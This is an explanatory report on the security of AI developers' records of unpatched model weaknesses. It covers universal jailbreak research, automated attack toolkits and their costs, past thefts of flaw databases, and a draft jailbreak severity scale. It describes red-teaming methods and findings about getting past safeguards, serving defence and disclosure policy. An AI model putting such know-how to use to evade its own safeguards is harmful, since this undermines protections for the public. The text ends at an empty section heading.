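# Protecting internal records of unpatched AI model weaknesses

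## What records of model weaknesses do AI developers keep, and why are they dangerous?

Developers of large AI models, along with hired specialists, government testers and independent researchers, look for ways to make a model do what its developer has tried to prevent. They also measure how much harm the model could help with once its protections are bypassed or removed. The developer keeps the findings in weakness records. Some of these cover problems that the developer has since fixed. Others are live records, meaning that the weakness still works on a model people can use. Someone who steals a live record can often use it without further research, and thieves have taken comparable stores of software flaws from companies and intelligence agencies.

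### The basic terms

Suppose a publisher offers readers a chatbot that must never reveal how a novel ends. The publisher trains it to decline such questions and closes the accounts of people who keep trying. Both measures are safeguards, which are anything that stops misuse of a model. The publisher also runs a classifier, a smaller AI system that checks each question and draft answer and blocks those it rates as likely to reveal an ending. A wording that gets one ending past all these safeguards is a jailbreak. If the same wording works for nearly every book in the catalogue, the jailbreak is universal.

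Testers define a "universal" jailbreak in different ways. Xander Davies, whose team attacks models at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, uses the term for a method that someone can reuse through all the exchanges a harmful project requires. He explains in *State of Jailbreaks* that a single toxic remark does not count. Other groups set a numerical threshold.

Elicitation means getting the best performance out of a model through better prompts, added tools or further training. A model that solves half a crossword at the first attempt may finish it when given a dictionary and allowed to check its answers, showing an ability that the first attempt did not reveal. A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause large-scale harm, for example with biological weapons or cyberattacks. Testers often use harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks.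 For example, they may ask a model to break into a practice network that they own.

The term "information hazard" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. His 2011 paper *Information Hazards* defines it as a risk that arises when true information spreads, or might spread, and either causes harm itself or enables someone to cause harm. For example, the location of a neighbour's spare key is useful to the family but could also help a burglar. By this definition, a weakness record is a hazard even while only the developer has it, because it might leak.

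### What the files contain, and what a thief would gain

The simplest record of a weakness is a working prompt. For *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) assembled 28 jailbreaks from submissions to Anthropic's bug bounty (a scheme that pays outsiders for flaws), from expert testers at the British and American government institutes, and from published research. Most came from experienced people attacking safeguards in actual use. Each is a template that a person can fill in without help from another AI model. A thief with such a catalogue would need little skill to get the model to do what it would otherwise refuse. The "jailbreak tax", a drop in answer quality that researchers once hoped jailbreaking would cause, disappears as models become more capable, according to 2026 work cited in *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues,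 2026).

A full transcript also contains the harmful answer, so a thief who has it no longer needs the model. A patch, i.e. a change that stops a known weakness from working, can't remove an answer that someone has already saved. Timm and colleagues, who work with the non-profit testing group FAR.AI, printed two abridged transcripts and gave the complete versions only to the companies concerned. Grading sheets pose the same problem, though less obviously. To score answers, the team collected ten responses to each harmful request from a model whose safeguards no longer held, then merged the key points of the compliant responses into a checklist. Anyone who has that checklist has a fair outline of a good harmful answer.

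Automated attack tools can produce new jailbreaks, so they keep much of their value even after the developer has patched every prompt they have found. FAR.AI's toolkit combines 67 techniques into more than a hundred million possible attacks. The team estimated that finding a universal jailbreak for one leading model would cost about $58 for an attacker who already had the toolkit. Developers search on a far larger scale. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours on automated searches for universal jailbreaks before it released GPT-5.6 in mid-2026. A thief who took the software and its results would benefit from that work without having to repeat it.

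An elicitation set-up makes a model better at a task, whether or not a safeguard restricts it. Staff at AISI spent two weeks improving the software around one leading model: its instructions, tools and way of handling long tasks. The model's score on a set of cyber exercises rose by nearly ten percentage points, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the UK government published in December 2025. The best set-up also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the text processing that an unoptimised one needed. A thief who stole such a set-up would get a model that was better at cyber attacks and cost less to run.

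Private test questions can be dangerous even without answers, because a novice often does not know what to ask. FAR.AI's team had a jailbroken AI model draft technical requests, selected 180 of them, and asked outside specialists to rate whether each made scientific sense and had little legitimate use. The team then revised those that fell short. A novice who reads the finished list learns which details matter. Theft also makes the test less reliable. Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026), in *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, point out that developers can train a model on prompts that become public, which raises its score without making it more robust.

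A thief can use capability results to decide which model is worth targeting. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that the institute tested three OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, on a simulated company network in which nobody had deliberately planted a way in. Two of the three solved the exercise. A complete log of such a run would be far more sensitive than these published results, because it would contain the steps the model took to break in.

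Notes on a classifier's boundary are perhaps the least obvious of these records. A developer that tunes a classifier learns which requests it blocks, which it lets through, and where its decision changes. An attacker without the notes has to find this out by trial and error against the live system, which costs money and may get an account closed. Maple and colleagues protect their own automated judge for this reason, publishing its scoring rules and error rates but withholding its prompts, its decision thresholds and the identity of the models inside it.

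### How a weakness record differs from a software bug report

A conventional bug report may state that a program mishandles a certain kind of file. Many reports include a demonstration, but where one does not, somebody still has to write code that exploits the flaw, and this can take skill and time. With a jailbreak, the demonstration is the finding. The developer needs the text to reproduce the problem, and an attacker would type the same text. This is why Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It*, regard a powerful jailbreak as unsafe to post openly before a fix: others could use it to harvest dangerous information in the meantime. (Adam Gleave heads FAR.AI and is also an author of its study.)

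Fixes are also less complete for AI models than for ordinary software. A software maker can usually find the faulty code and correct it. A model's behaviour comes from billions of learned numbers, with no single faulty line to correct, so the developer trains the model on further examples or adjusts a classifier. That may stop the exact prompt and some similar ones, but a record of the patched weakness can still be useful to an attacker. Timm and colleagues built their study around this gap. They expected prompts copied word for word from public sources to work poorly, since companies patch the widely shared ones, so they took the underlying idea from each and wrote a new prompt.

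There is disagreement about how hard it is to fix jailbreaks thoroughly. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for them because, it says, repairs need long-term work across several disciplines. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reject this argument because some methods let a defender block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. The evidence suggests that the two sides are partly describing different tasks. OpenAI describes reproducing, mitigating and retesting jailbreaks one at a time as reports come in, but the strongest safeguards in FAR.AI's tests appear to have taken more than a year of repeated improvement.

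Resistance can slip again when a new model replaces an old one, so a weakness that a developer has recorded as fixed may become exploitable again. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports that OpenAI saw regressions in jailbreak resistance in GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol and adjusted how both models refuse high-risk requests. He judges that this solved only part of the problem. FAR.AI's comparison of two successive Grok models found uneven changes. Experts built ten attacks that were universal for biology on Grok 4.3 and none that were on Grok 4.5, but the newer model did no better, or did worse, in the other four domains.

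One technique may also work on several companies' models. A software flaw usually affects a single product, except when it is in a shared component, but jailbreaks exploit behaviors that models from different companies have in common. FAR.AI ran the same 500 expert-built attacks on every flagship model and found that 385 were universal on SpaceXAI's Grok 4.5 and 231 on Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These counts total 616, so at least 116 attacks must have been universal on both, though perhaps for different kinds of request. Attacks don't always transfer, and none was universal on the Anthropic or OpenAI models. Still, someone who stole one company's records could obtain attacks that work on a competitor's models and that the competitor doesn't know about.

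Finally, when a developer releases a model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, anyone can keep a copy and run it. AISI notes that nobody can then patch a jailbreak, because the defender no longer hosts the model. Records of the model's weaknesses therefore stay useful to attackers for as long as people use it. These are not necessarily the most valuable records to steal, though. According to AISI, basic techniques already strip trained-in refusals from open-weight models cheaply, so a secret jailbreak gives an attacker little extra help. An elicitation set-up that makes the same model more capable could help considerably more.

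### How common live records are

AISI has studied more than 30 leading AI systems since November 2023, and it has found a universal jailbreak in every system whose safeguards it tested. The jailbroken models gave forbidden information about as accurately as similarly capable models without safeguards. AISI also compared the biological misuse safeguards of two models released six months apart. Its experts broke the first model's in 10 minutes with an attack that was already public, but needed over seven hours and a new attack to break the second's. Davies reports a similar gap within a single model, which took roughly five hours to break for biological requests and ten minutes for other harmful ones. He credits the improvement in safeguards to deliberate investment by companies, and expects attackers to keep adapting.

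FAR.AI's July 2026 study reports its results as counts, while AISI reports hours. Timm and colleagues took most of their 67 techniques from public sources and combined them into two pools of attacks. A computer drew 1,000 combinations at random, and one experienced tester composed 500 by hand. The team tested the attacks on the flagship models of four companies, using 360 harmful requests split evenly across five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber. To save money, they tested in stages. They tried each attack on 8 requests in a domain, then tried those that succeeded on at least half on 24 new ones. They tried the attacks that again succeeded on at least half on all 72 requests in that domain, and counted an attack as universal if it succeeded on at least 75% of them.

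| Model (developer) | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-built attacks | Estimated cost of finding one by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found; at least about $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found; at least about $14,000 |

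The $14,000 figure from *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) is a statistical lower bound, and the true cost could be much higher. The counts for the two weaker models are probably too low. A manual check of 600 responses found that the automated scoring missed about 24% of real jailbreaks and wrongly counted about 2% of failed attempts as jailbreaks. The team did not check whether the harmful answers were correct or how much they would help a real attacker, so the counts measure how often safeguards fail but not how serious each failure is.

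The difference between the two pools shows roughly how much a tester's private notes could help an attacker. Both pools drew on the same techniques, and the tester contributed knowledge of which ones tend to work together. With that knowledge, the share of attacks that succeeded rose from about 6% to 77% on Grok 4.5 and from about 2% to 46% on Gemini 3.1 Pro. A file that recorded only this kind of knowledge, with no finished prompts, would still save an attacker most of the search.

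The zeros in FAR.AI's table may understate the models' weaknesses, because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to the target's responses, which cost more to run and can work better against strong safeguards. FAR.AI also found no universal jailbreak in GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, but The Decoder reported that AISI had developed one in six hours and that it worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI supplied. OpenAI updated its safeguards several times afterwards, which may explain part of the difference, but AISI could not verify how well the final version held. Penligent, a security vendor summarising OpenAI's safety documentation, writes that AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in the successor, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch. OpenAI dealt with the specific attacks, but AISI expected more testing to uncover similar ones. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave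 also mentioned a recent universal jailbreak that got GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models with a zero in FAR.AI's table, to help with cyberattacks.

Every leading developer probably has records of unpatched weaknesses at any given time, because testers keep finding new ones, fixes take time, and some fixes only partly work. Nobody outside the companies can say how many such records exist. Barton-Cooper and Gleave complain that confidentiality agreements hide both the extent of the problem and how quickly developers fix it.

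### Why developers keep them

Developers need these records, even though deleting them would remove the risk of theft. They use examples of successful attacks to train classifiers and to teach models to refuse. Timm and colleagues advise companies to turn each jailbreak they find into a reusable template and run it against future models. The regressions in GPT-6.2 show why a company would want to test a new model against old attacks.

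The records also support a company's safety claims to others. Maple and colleagues argue that outsiders should not have to rely on a developer's word, and that testers should preserve prompts, outputs, timestamps and scores for authorised reviewers to examine. However, Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite a 2024 warning from legal scholars that fear of lawsuits may discourage developers from documenting risks, since a written record could help a plaintiff prove negligence.

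## How have stores of unpatched flaws leaked before?

Software companies have long logged faults in databases called bug trackers. Like an AI developer's weakness records, some entries describe security flaws that attackers could use until someone fixes them. Intruders have copied such entries at Mozilla, Microsoft and F5. An employee of HackerOne misused flaw reports that he handled at work, and a manager at Trenchant sold finished attack tools. An attack that hit British hospitals used hacking tools that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had lost. AI developers and their contractors have also leaked confidential material, but as of early December 2026 no one has publicly reported a theft of weakness records from them.

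### Intruders at Mozilla and Microsoft

Mozilla, the non-profit organisation behind the Firefox browser, lets anyone read most entries in its bug tracker, Bugzilla, but only certain privileged users can open the ones that concern security. According to Mozilla's September 2015 FAQ, *Improving Security for Bugzilla*, one privileged user had apparently used the same password for Bugzilla and another website. An attacker obtained the password through a breach of that website and used it to log in to Bugzilla.

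An attacker could read private entries in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, from at least September 2014 and perhaps from September 2013. The attacker opened 185 of them, according to Bugzilla's logs. Of these, 110 were private for reasons other than software security, 22 described minor flaws and 53 described severe ones. Mozilla had already fixed 43 of the severe flaws in the released version of Firefox by the time the attacker read about them, but the other ten could still be exploited. Mozilla fixed two of those less than a week after the attacker opened the entry, five more within 36 days, and the last three after 131, 157 and 335 days.

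At least one of the ten flaws led to harm. Mozilla believes the attacker used it to collect private data from Firefox users who visited a Russian news site. The attacker had less time with this flaw than with the three that stayed open for months. Mozilla patched it on 6 August 2015, less than 36 days after the attacker read the entry, but the attack came before the patch.

On 27 August Mozilla released versions of Firefox that fixed every remaining flaw the attacker could have used, and about a week later it announced the theft. It made privileged users change their passwords and log in with a second proof of identity. It also reduced the number of such users, limited what each could do, and checked their activity more often. In the same month, Rapid7's *Bugzilla Privileged Bug Disclosure (CVE-2015-4499)* (2015) covered a fault in the Bugzilla software itself, which could let an outsider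 open private reports without a stolen password on trackers that granted access by email address.

Microsoft had lost similar information two years before Mozilla's announcement, but the public did not learn of it until October 2017, when five former employees described the breach to Reuters. Menn (2017), in *Microsoft's own bug tracking database was hacked in 2013*, reported that a skilled hacking group used a flaw in Java to take over employees' Apple computers, then moved from there into company networks. The group also broke into Apple, Facebook and Twitter in the same campaign. Microsoft's bug tracker described critical, unfixed flaws in Windows and other widely used programs, and the former employees said that little more than a password protected it. They did not say how many entries were stolen or how long the group had access, but they thought Microsoft had probably fixed the flaws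 within months.

Microsoft then tried to work out whether anyone had used the stolen information. Its staff compared the timing of breaches at other organisations with the dates when each flaw was entered in the tracker and patched. According to the former employees, the study found that attackers had used flaws listed in the tracker but could have learned of them elsewhere. Microsoft took this as grounds for not disclosing the breach. Three of the five told Menn that the study had too little data to support its conclusion. It relied partly on automatic crash reports to tell when attacks had begun, and security experts pointed out that most sophisticated attacks cause no crash. Computers that hold sensitive government data are also the least likely to send such reports. Microsoft declined to discuss the incident, so outsiders cannot check who is right.

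Even a better study might not have settled the matter, because an attacker who uses a flaw listed in a stolen file may have found it independently, which is called rediscovery. Likewise, if a developer saw strangers using a jailbreak from its own records, that would be weak evidence of a leak, because many people search for jailbreaks, often starting from the same public techniques.

The two companies ended up with similar protections, since Microsoft also began to require a second proof of identity and separated its tracker from the rest of the corporate network. Mozilla published the counts, the exposure times and the cause, and urged its users to update. One of its executives later told Menn that it did so partly to help other companies learn. Microsoft's only public statement, by contrast, mentioned malicious software on a small number of computers in February 2013 but left out the bug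 tracker. Its customers therefore had no reason to look for break-ins that used the stolen flaws, and other companies had no warning that bug trackers had become a target.

According to the former employees, Microsoft's defence was that patches were in many cases already available. This argument has some merit, but it also weakens the case for secrecy, because announcing a theft does little harm once the flaws no longer work. Mozilla waited until then to make its announcement. An AI developer might find this harder, because patches for jailbreaks are often partial. The stolen records may never all become harmless, so the developer would have to choose between announcing the theft while some of the flaws still work and saying nothing for a long time.

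### F5 and the expired logs

In a more recent theft, hackers broke into F5, whose BIG-IP products direct and protect network traffic for government agencies and most of the largest American companies. According to a Bloomberg report carried by Insurance Journal (2025), the hackers got in during late 2023 through F5's own software, which staff had left exposed to the internet against the advice F5 gives its customers. They secured a lasting foothold and then did almost nothing for more than a year. People who had heard F5's account said this is a common tactic against companies that delete their security logs after about a year to save money, since the record of the break-in is gone by the time anyone looks.

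F5 discovered intruders in its systems on 9 August 2025. They had downloaded some of BIG-IP's source code and information about flaws that F5 was still working to fix. People familiar with the investigation blamed Chinese state hackers, but a Chinese official denied the accusation. F5 told the public only in October, and RH-ISAC's *F5 States Threat Actors Accessed Undisclosed BIG-IP Flaws and Source Code* attributes the delay to a request from the US Department of Justice. F5 published updates that fixed the high-severity flaws described in the stolen files, and the US government's cybersecurity agency ordered federal agencies to identify and update their F5 products by 22 October.

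In *Lessons we are learning from our security incident* (2025), F5's security chief wrote that the company's controls had been "uneven". He knew of no attack that had used the stolen flaws and of no critical flaw still undisclosed, but he based this on "available logs", which would be incomplete if the intruders had waited for older logs to expire. F5 has since improved its monitoring and its own patching, and planned a bug bounty. The stolen source code may matter for longer than the flaw reports. Experts feared that the hackers would search it for new flaws, which patching the old ones would not prevent. For an AI developer, the closest equivalent to the source code is an automated attack tool.

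### Insiders at HackerOne and Trenchant

HackerOne runs bug bounties for other companies, and its staff sort the incoming reports. In 2022 one staff member copied details from reports he was handling and, using the name "rzlr", submitted them to the same customers outside HackerOne's platform, asking for a reward. He had access to the reports from 4 April to 23 June and approached seven customers, according to The Stack (2022). Vumetric's *Rogue HackerOne employee steals bug reports to sell on the side* (2022) reports that he collected money in "a handful" of cases.

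A customer uncovered the scheme. Researchers often find the same flaw, so a duplicate report is not suspicious in itself, and HackerOne at first had an innocent explanation for this one. The customer doubted it and also complained of an intimidating tone. HackerOne began to investigate on 22 June, identified a likely culprit within 11 hours and cut off his access within a day. Its staff had also traced the bounty payments to an account they could link to him. By 29 June HackerOne had notified the seven customers, and it fired him the next day. According to Malwarebytes' *HackerOne insider fired for trying to claim other people’s bounties* (2022), HackerOne could also tell each affected customer which reports he had opened and when, and it believed that nobody had used the flaws in an attack.

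HackerOne had little to fix in its basic access rules. Its co-founder Alex Rice rejected the suggestion that too many employees could read the database, since the employee involved read these reports as part of his daily work. The employee's background, criminal-record and reference checks had turned up nothing. HackerOne responded by improving its logging, separating customers' data more strictly and hiring more people to watch for insiders. Analysts quoted in TechTarget's *HackerOne incident raises concerns for insider threats* were more worried that an insider could pass reports to criminals or sell them to makers of hacking tools. The employee was caught because he contacted the victims, and in those cases no customer would have received a strange message.

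Trenchant, a unit of the American defence contractor L3Harris, develops exploits (working programs that take advantage of a software flaw) and sells them only to the US government and some of its allies. Many are zero-days, meaning that the software's maker doesn't yet know of the flaw or has no patch for it. Peter Williams, an Australian executive at Trenchant who became its general manager in October 2024, stole at least eight exploit components over three years and sold them to a Russian broker. The broker openly advertises the Russian government as one of its customers, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's February 2026 press release, *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*.

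Trenchant kept its code on an air-gapped network, which has no internet connection, but this did not stop Williams because he was allowed to use the network. He copied files to a portable hard drive at the offices in Washington and Sydney, moved them to a personal computer and removed anything that pointed to him or the company. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) describes the deals using court documents. Williams first contacted the buyer in April 2022 under a false name and signed a contract worth about $240,000. A later contract promised $2 million for a single item. Payment depended first on whether the code worked and then on whether it kept working. In one deal, he also agreed to provide support for $10,000 a month. In total, the contracts promised more than $4 million, of which he received at least $1.3 million.

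The buyer was paying for flaws to stay unpatched. A jailbreak seller could offer the same terms to an employee of an AI developer, who would be unusually able to meet them because they could see which fixes were coming and adjust the stolen method to keep it working.

Trenchant discovered the leak in October 2024, two and a half years after the first deal, when it learned that a foreign broker had one of its components. It opened an internal inquiry and put Williams in charge of the investigator. The inquiry found no breach of the secure network, but it did find that a former employee had improperly connected an air-gapped device to the internet. In 2025 Trenchant also dismissed another worker. Colleagues said the company suspected him of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser, which he denied doing. Williams made another sale in June 2025, days before he met the FBI to discuss the theft,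 and confessed that August when agents showed him their evidence.

A court sentenced a former L3Harris executive to 87 months in prison for selling stolen zero-day exploits. He admitted that the thefts had cost Trenchant $35 million. CyberScoop's *Ex-L3Harris executive sentenced to 87 months in prison for selling zero-day exploits* reports that the US Treasury sanctioned Operation Zero, which appeared from details of the plea hearing to be the broker involved. Prosecutors did not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing, according to the same article.

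The harm to other people is harder to trace. Williams recognised his own code in use by a South Korean broker, so at least one tool had spread beyond its first buyer, and he went on to sell another. In 2026 Google described Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones that it had seen three different groups use during 2025. Help Net Security's *Coruna* identifies them as a surveillance company's customer in February, a suspected Russian espionage group attacking Ukrainian websites in July, and the operators of fake Chinese gambling and cryptocurrency sites in December. Franceschi-Bicchierai (2026), in *L3Harris faces scrutiny over lapses in downstream due diligence*, reported that L3Harris had probably built the kit. A link to Williams's sales is suspected but unconfirmed. Most of the flaws in the kit were years old and already had patches, so its buyers were relying on people who had not updated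 their phones.

### From the NSA to WannaCry

The most harmful known leak was of an intelligence agency's finished hacking tools. In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing tools that observers soon traced to the NSA. One of them, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in Windows, and the NSA had reportedly used it for five years without telling Microsoft about the flaw, according to IBTimes UK's *Did the NSA know it was hacked?*.

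How the tools got out is still unknown. One NSA employee, Nghia Hoang Pho, was sentenced to 66 months in prison for taking home "massive troves" of classified material (U.S. Department of Justice, *Former NSA Employee Sentenced to Prison*). The security company Kaspersky found that malicious software had already infected his home computer. That would have given an outsider a way to get the files, but The Hacker News (2018) notes that neither the NSA nor the Justice Department has linked Pho to the Shadow Brokers.

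The NSA warned Microsoft after learning of the theft, according to Packet Storm's *Fearing Shadow Brokers Leak NSA Reported Critical Flaw To Microsoft*, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. Russo, writing for Indiana University, notes that the Shadow Brokers had by then shown only screenshots of file names. They published the Windows tools about thirty days after the patch. Microsoft could therefore truthfully say it had already fixed most of the flaws, though Fortune (2017) noted that versions it no longer maintained, such as Windows Vista, might still be exposed.

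The warning came early enough for a patch to be released, but it did not prevent an attack. In May 2017 somebody built EternalBlue into WannaCry, a program that spread by itself between computers, encrypted files and demanded a ransom. It infected more than 300,000 machines within days, including computers in British hospitals. Most victims were organisations that had not installed the update. Criminals also adapted other tools from the same collection and sold them on underground forums, according to a second report in Fortune (2017).

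Critics blamed the NSA for telling Microsoft but not the public. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military and objected to hoarding flaws at all. A developer that hosts its own AI model can patch it for every user at once, so nobody is left running an unpatched version, as the victims of WannaCry were. But the Windows patch stopped EternalBlue completely on any machine that had it, and patches for jailbreaks seldom work that well.

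### Leaks at AI developers and their contractors

Several leaks at AI companies have become public, and they come close to the subject without clearly including weakness records.

By April 2023 a hacker had broken into an online forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their work and had taken details about the design of the company's technology. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told the staff and the board that April, according to *OpenAI Secrets Stolen in 2023 After Internal Forum Was Hacked* (Jackson, 2024), which draws on a report in The New York Times. They thought the hacker had no link to a foreign government, so they did not tell the police. They also did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. The breach became public in July 2024. The accounts do not mention jailbreaks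 or capability tests, though staff could have discussed either in such a forum.

Contractors have been another source of leaks. Data-labelling firms hire thousands of remote workers to write and grade examples for training AI models, and must give them instructions. Futurism reported that in 2025 the magazine Inc. uncovered safety guidelines from one such firm, Surge AI, on medical advice, hate speech, violence and sexual content. Such guidelines would be less useful to an attacker than notes on a classifier's actual boundary, because they show where a developer wants its model to refuse rather than where it fails to.

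The breach of Mercor in March 2026 was more serious. Mercor supplies several competing AI developers with experts who write and grade training material. ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race* reports that a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed on 30 March to have taken four terabytes of Mercor's data. Mercor confirmed an attack and tied it to LiteLLM, an open-source program that outsiders had tampered with, according to ClaimDepot's *Mercor Data Breach* (2026). The Next Web (2026) reported that the breach may have exposed how the developers select data and train their models. Meta paused its work with Mercor, and OpenAI began an investigation but kept its projects running.

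The Mercor leak came closer to exposing weakness records than any other leak at an AI company or supplier. Published analyses of the allegedly stolen files mention evaluation rubrics (grading sheets), which are dangerous when they cover a harmful task. It is not public whether the files included rubrics of that kind. Most of Mercor's work seems to have been ordinary professional tasks, so the loss is more likely commercial.

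The Mercor data helped with a further breach within weeks. On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model it considered too good at finding software flaws for general release, and offered it to about 40 companies. On the same day a few members of a private chat group got access to it. One of them worked for a contractor that evaluated Anthropic's models, and SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the group used that person's credentials. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos* that the group then guessed where the model was, using details of Anthropic's past practices exposed in the Mercor breach. Anthropic said it had no sign that the activity had gone beyond the contractor's systems. The group reportedly did not use the model for hacking.

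No report of the Mythos case mentions stolen test results or jailbreaks, but an account at a firm that evaluates models is the kind that could open them. Such firms also tend to serve more than one developer. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reported that security incidents at all three companies had involved the same outside testing company. Those incidents were not thefts of records, but a thief who broke into a shared tester's systems might find the weaknesses of several companies' models. Sharing sensitive records with other outside organisations carries a similar risk. Microsoft has suspected a leak from the programme that gives security companies early notice of flaws in Microsoft's products, and hackers have broken into a US government database on security at chemical plants.

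The public record contains no confirmed theft of weakness records from an AI developer, but this is only limited reassurance because companies can keep such thefts quiet. Microsoft said nothing about its stolen bug reports for more than four years, and the public learned of them only because former employees talked. OpenAI kept quiet about a hack in 2023 on the grounds that the hacker had taken nothing about customers, and the same reasoning would apply to a stolen file of jailbreaks. Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were looking into tens of thousands of security incidents. Mills presents these as a sign that companies have trouble controlling their AI systems, so the figure does not measure theft, but it does suggest how much can happen before outsiders hear of it.

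A developer might not know of a theft either. Copying a jailbreak leaves the original file unchanged, and the person who uses the copy looks like any other user who has found a way past the safeguards.

### What the cases have in common

In most of these thefts, getting into the store itself took little technical skill. Intruders reached Mozilla's private reports with a reused password. Microsoft's had little protection beyond a password, although the hackers needed more skill to reach the network around them. The Mythos group got in with a contractor's ordinary account. Companies that spend heavily on protecting their products had treated the list of faults in those products as routine office data. Discussing the Microsoft breach with Menn, Mark Weatherford, a former US cybersecurity official, said that firms should guard a bug database as strictly as their intellectual property.

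Williams and the HackerOne employee both had permission to open what they took, so stronger defences against outsiders would not have stopped them. Williams's seniority also gave him influence over the search for the thief. AI developers face the same risk from insiders, because the people who repair a model's weaknesses have to read about them.

Detection was slow and often depended on someone outside the company. The HackerOne employee worked for about eleven weeks before a customer complained, Trenchant noticed only after its code had turned up abroad, and the intruders at F5 went undetected for nearly two years. How well each company could assess the damage depended largely on its logs. Mozilla could identify every entry the attacker had opened and work out how long each flaw had remained usable, but F5 could assess only the period its surviving logs covered.

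## How can the danger of a single record be judged?

After the theft from its bug tracker, Mozilla could tell the public how many of the stolen entries described severe flaws. An AI developer would struggle to do the same for stolen jailbreaks, because the industry has no settled way of grading them. In 2026, the US government restricted one of Anthropic's models over a jailbreak whose severity, according to the think tank CNAS (2026), was still in dispute. Anthropic then described the lack of a settled grading method in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), published on 30 June, and released a draft scale within days.

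### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale covers only jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. Its levels run from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical), and Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes, adds the scores and converts the total into a level.

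Capability gain is the most important axis. It measures uplift, meaning how much more the jailbreak lets an attacker do than other tools, including weaker AI models, already allow. The top score of 4 is for output that matches an expert's work or greatly speeds experts up, with severe consequences if misused. Unreliable output scores lower because the attacker needs expertise to pick out the answers that work. If the capability gain is zero, the assessor stops there and rates the finding CJS-0, however easy or well known the technique is.

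Breadth is the number of different targets, tasks or types of attack that a technique works on. A technique that works on a single software flaw scores zero. Breadth matters partly because many attacks have several steps, and a broad technique is more likely to help with every step.

Ease of weaponisation measures how little work it takes to turn a known technique into a running attack. A jailbreak that works on the first or second try scores high, and one that takes skilled prompting and many retries scores low. The skill here is with language models, whereas capability gain concerns skill at hacking. A jailbreak could take very patient prompting and still produce something that a veteran hacker could not have written.

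Finally, discoverability is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique. It gets the maximum score if the technique is public or so easy to find that it might as well be. It scores zero if finding the technique takes months of specialist work, if a trusted reporter is keeping it confidential, or both.

The total gives a provisional level, which assessors may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three examples of reasons to raise it. A single output may be alarming enough, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software, even if the technique that produced it is narrow or unreliable. The developer may have no prospect of a fix, or the jailbreak may combine with other unfixed findings into something materially worse. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, reports the company's examples for the two ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt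 that turns off safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is CJS-4, and a jailbreak that yields a database attack found in common tutorials is CJS-0.

Anthropic illustrates the effect of time with Log4Shell, a flaw made public in December 2021 in logging software that many other programs contain. In two hypothetical cases, someone jailbreaks a model that month and the model finds the flaw when no other tool can, so the jailbreak is rated severe. In a third case, the model does the same thing today. Every security scanner now detects Log4Shell, so the jailbreak adds no capability and its rating drops to CJS-0.

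A weakness record can therefore become less dangerous without a patch, because other tools begin to offer the same help. A developer that scores each record only once, at filing, will guard some old records too closely. If the baseline includes competitors' models, each company can also call its own jailbreaks minor because a rival's model would give the same help. That fairly describes the danger one leak adds, but if every developer reasons this way, none has much reason to fix the shared problem.

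### What a leak does to the score

Suppose a specialist team spends months finding a jailbreak and tells only the developer. The jailbreak's discoverability score is zero. If somebody then steals the record and posts it online, discoverability rises to its maximum, even though the model and the technique have not changed. The total score also rises, perhaps by enough to move the jailbreak up a level.

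So a confidential record's score is already based on the assumption that the technique will stay secret. This is sensible for deciding how urgently to respond to a report, which is the use Anthropic had in mind. But the score would be a poor guide to how securely to store the record, because good secrecy produces a low score, which then seems to justify weaker secrecy. A developer could avoid this circularity by scoring each record twice, once as things stand and once as if the technique were public. The difference shows how much of the low rating depends on secrecy. The other three axes need no such adjustment. Ease of weaponisation, in particular, is rated for someone who already has the technique, as a thief would.

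The draft's wording of the axis also treats being hard to find and being secret as the same thing. A jailbreak that any competent tester could find in an afternoon, but that only one trusted person has reported so far, fits the descriptions for both full marks and zero. The two properties differ whenever several people are searching at once, and the difference is important for a store of records because secrecy protects little if the technique is easy to find.

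### Criticism and other scales

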